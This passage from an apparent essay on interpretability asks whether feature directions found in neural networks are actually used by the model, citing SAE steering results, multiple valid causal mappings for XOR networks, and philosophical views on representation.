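If colour and shape contribute separately, this is zero for every logit. If the network also had a neuron that detected "no entry" signs by computing $\text{ReLU}(\text{red}+\text{circle}-1)$, where red and circle are each 1 or 0, the four values for that neuron would be 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the result would be 1. Then one part of the network would use the colours and shapes separately while another used the combination, and we would need both descriptions of the same layer.

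In real models, too, a direction can meet one condition without meeting another. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) scored SAE features on how well they capture patterns in the input and on whether they have an understandable effect on the output. Few features scored highly on both. Steering changes a model's output by adding a feature direction to its activations, and discarding features with low output scores made it two to three times as effective. This shows that the inputs that activate a direction are a poor guide to what the direction does. It doesn't prove that the discarded directions are unused, because a feature might matter a great deal to the next few layers without having an effect on the output that a person would recognise.

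The two conditions also don't guarantee a unique answer. Besides labelling neurons, Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms for XOR by intervention. They changed a variable in the algorithm, made the corresponding change to the neurons, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. In the same small network, 159 mappings of the algorithms onto neurons passed perfectly, including at least one for each algorithm. Across networks of different sizes, fewer than 2 percent had exactly one perfect mapping. The median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five.

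A realist can point out that XOR puts few constraints on an explanation, since it has only four possible inputs (apart from some added noise) and one output. In some support of this, the number of explanations fell when Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once. But it stopped falling significantly after four gates, and it rose with network size, which gives little reason to hope that large models will be easier. A pragmatist would say that the remaining explanations are like the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which posit different things and make the same predictions. Even so, the tests ruled out many candidates, so choosing among the remaining explanations leaves much less freedom than choosing directions arbitrarily.

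"Use" is also a matter of degree. The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Ben Levinstein say the same about belief in language models. In their view, the more fully a state meets their criteria, the more helpful it is to think of it as a belief. How strict to be depends partly on the purpose. Someone who wants to guarantee that a model is safe needs a more precise account of what it uses than someone who only wants to steer it.

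Finally, some of what a network has learned may not correspond to a direction at all. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, treats the idea that networks use directions to represent concepts as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Smith, drawing on another essay by Dennett, gives the example of a chess program that always moves its knights correctly. The program might look up a stored rule, or its circuits and heuristics might together produce the same behaviour without representing the rule anywhere. In the second case, an analyst searching for a direction that represents the rule might still find one that predicts legal knight moves, but the program wouldn't be using it to choose them.
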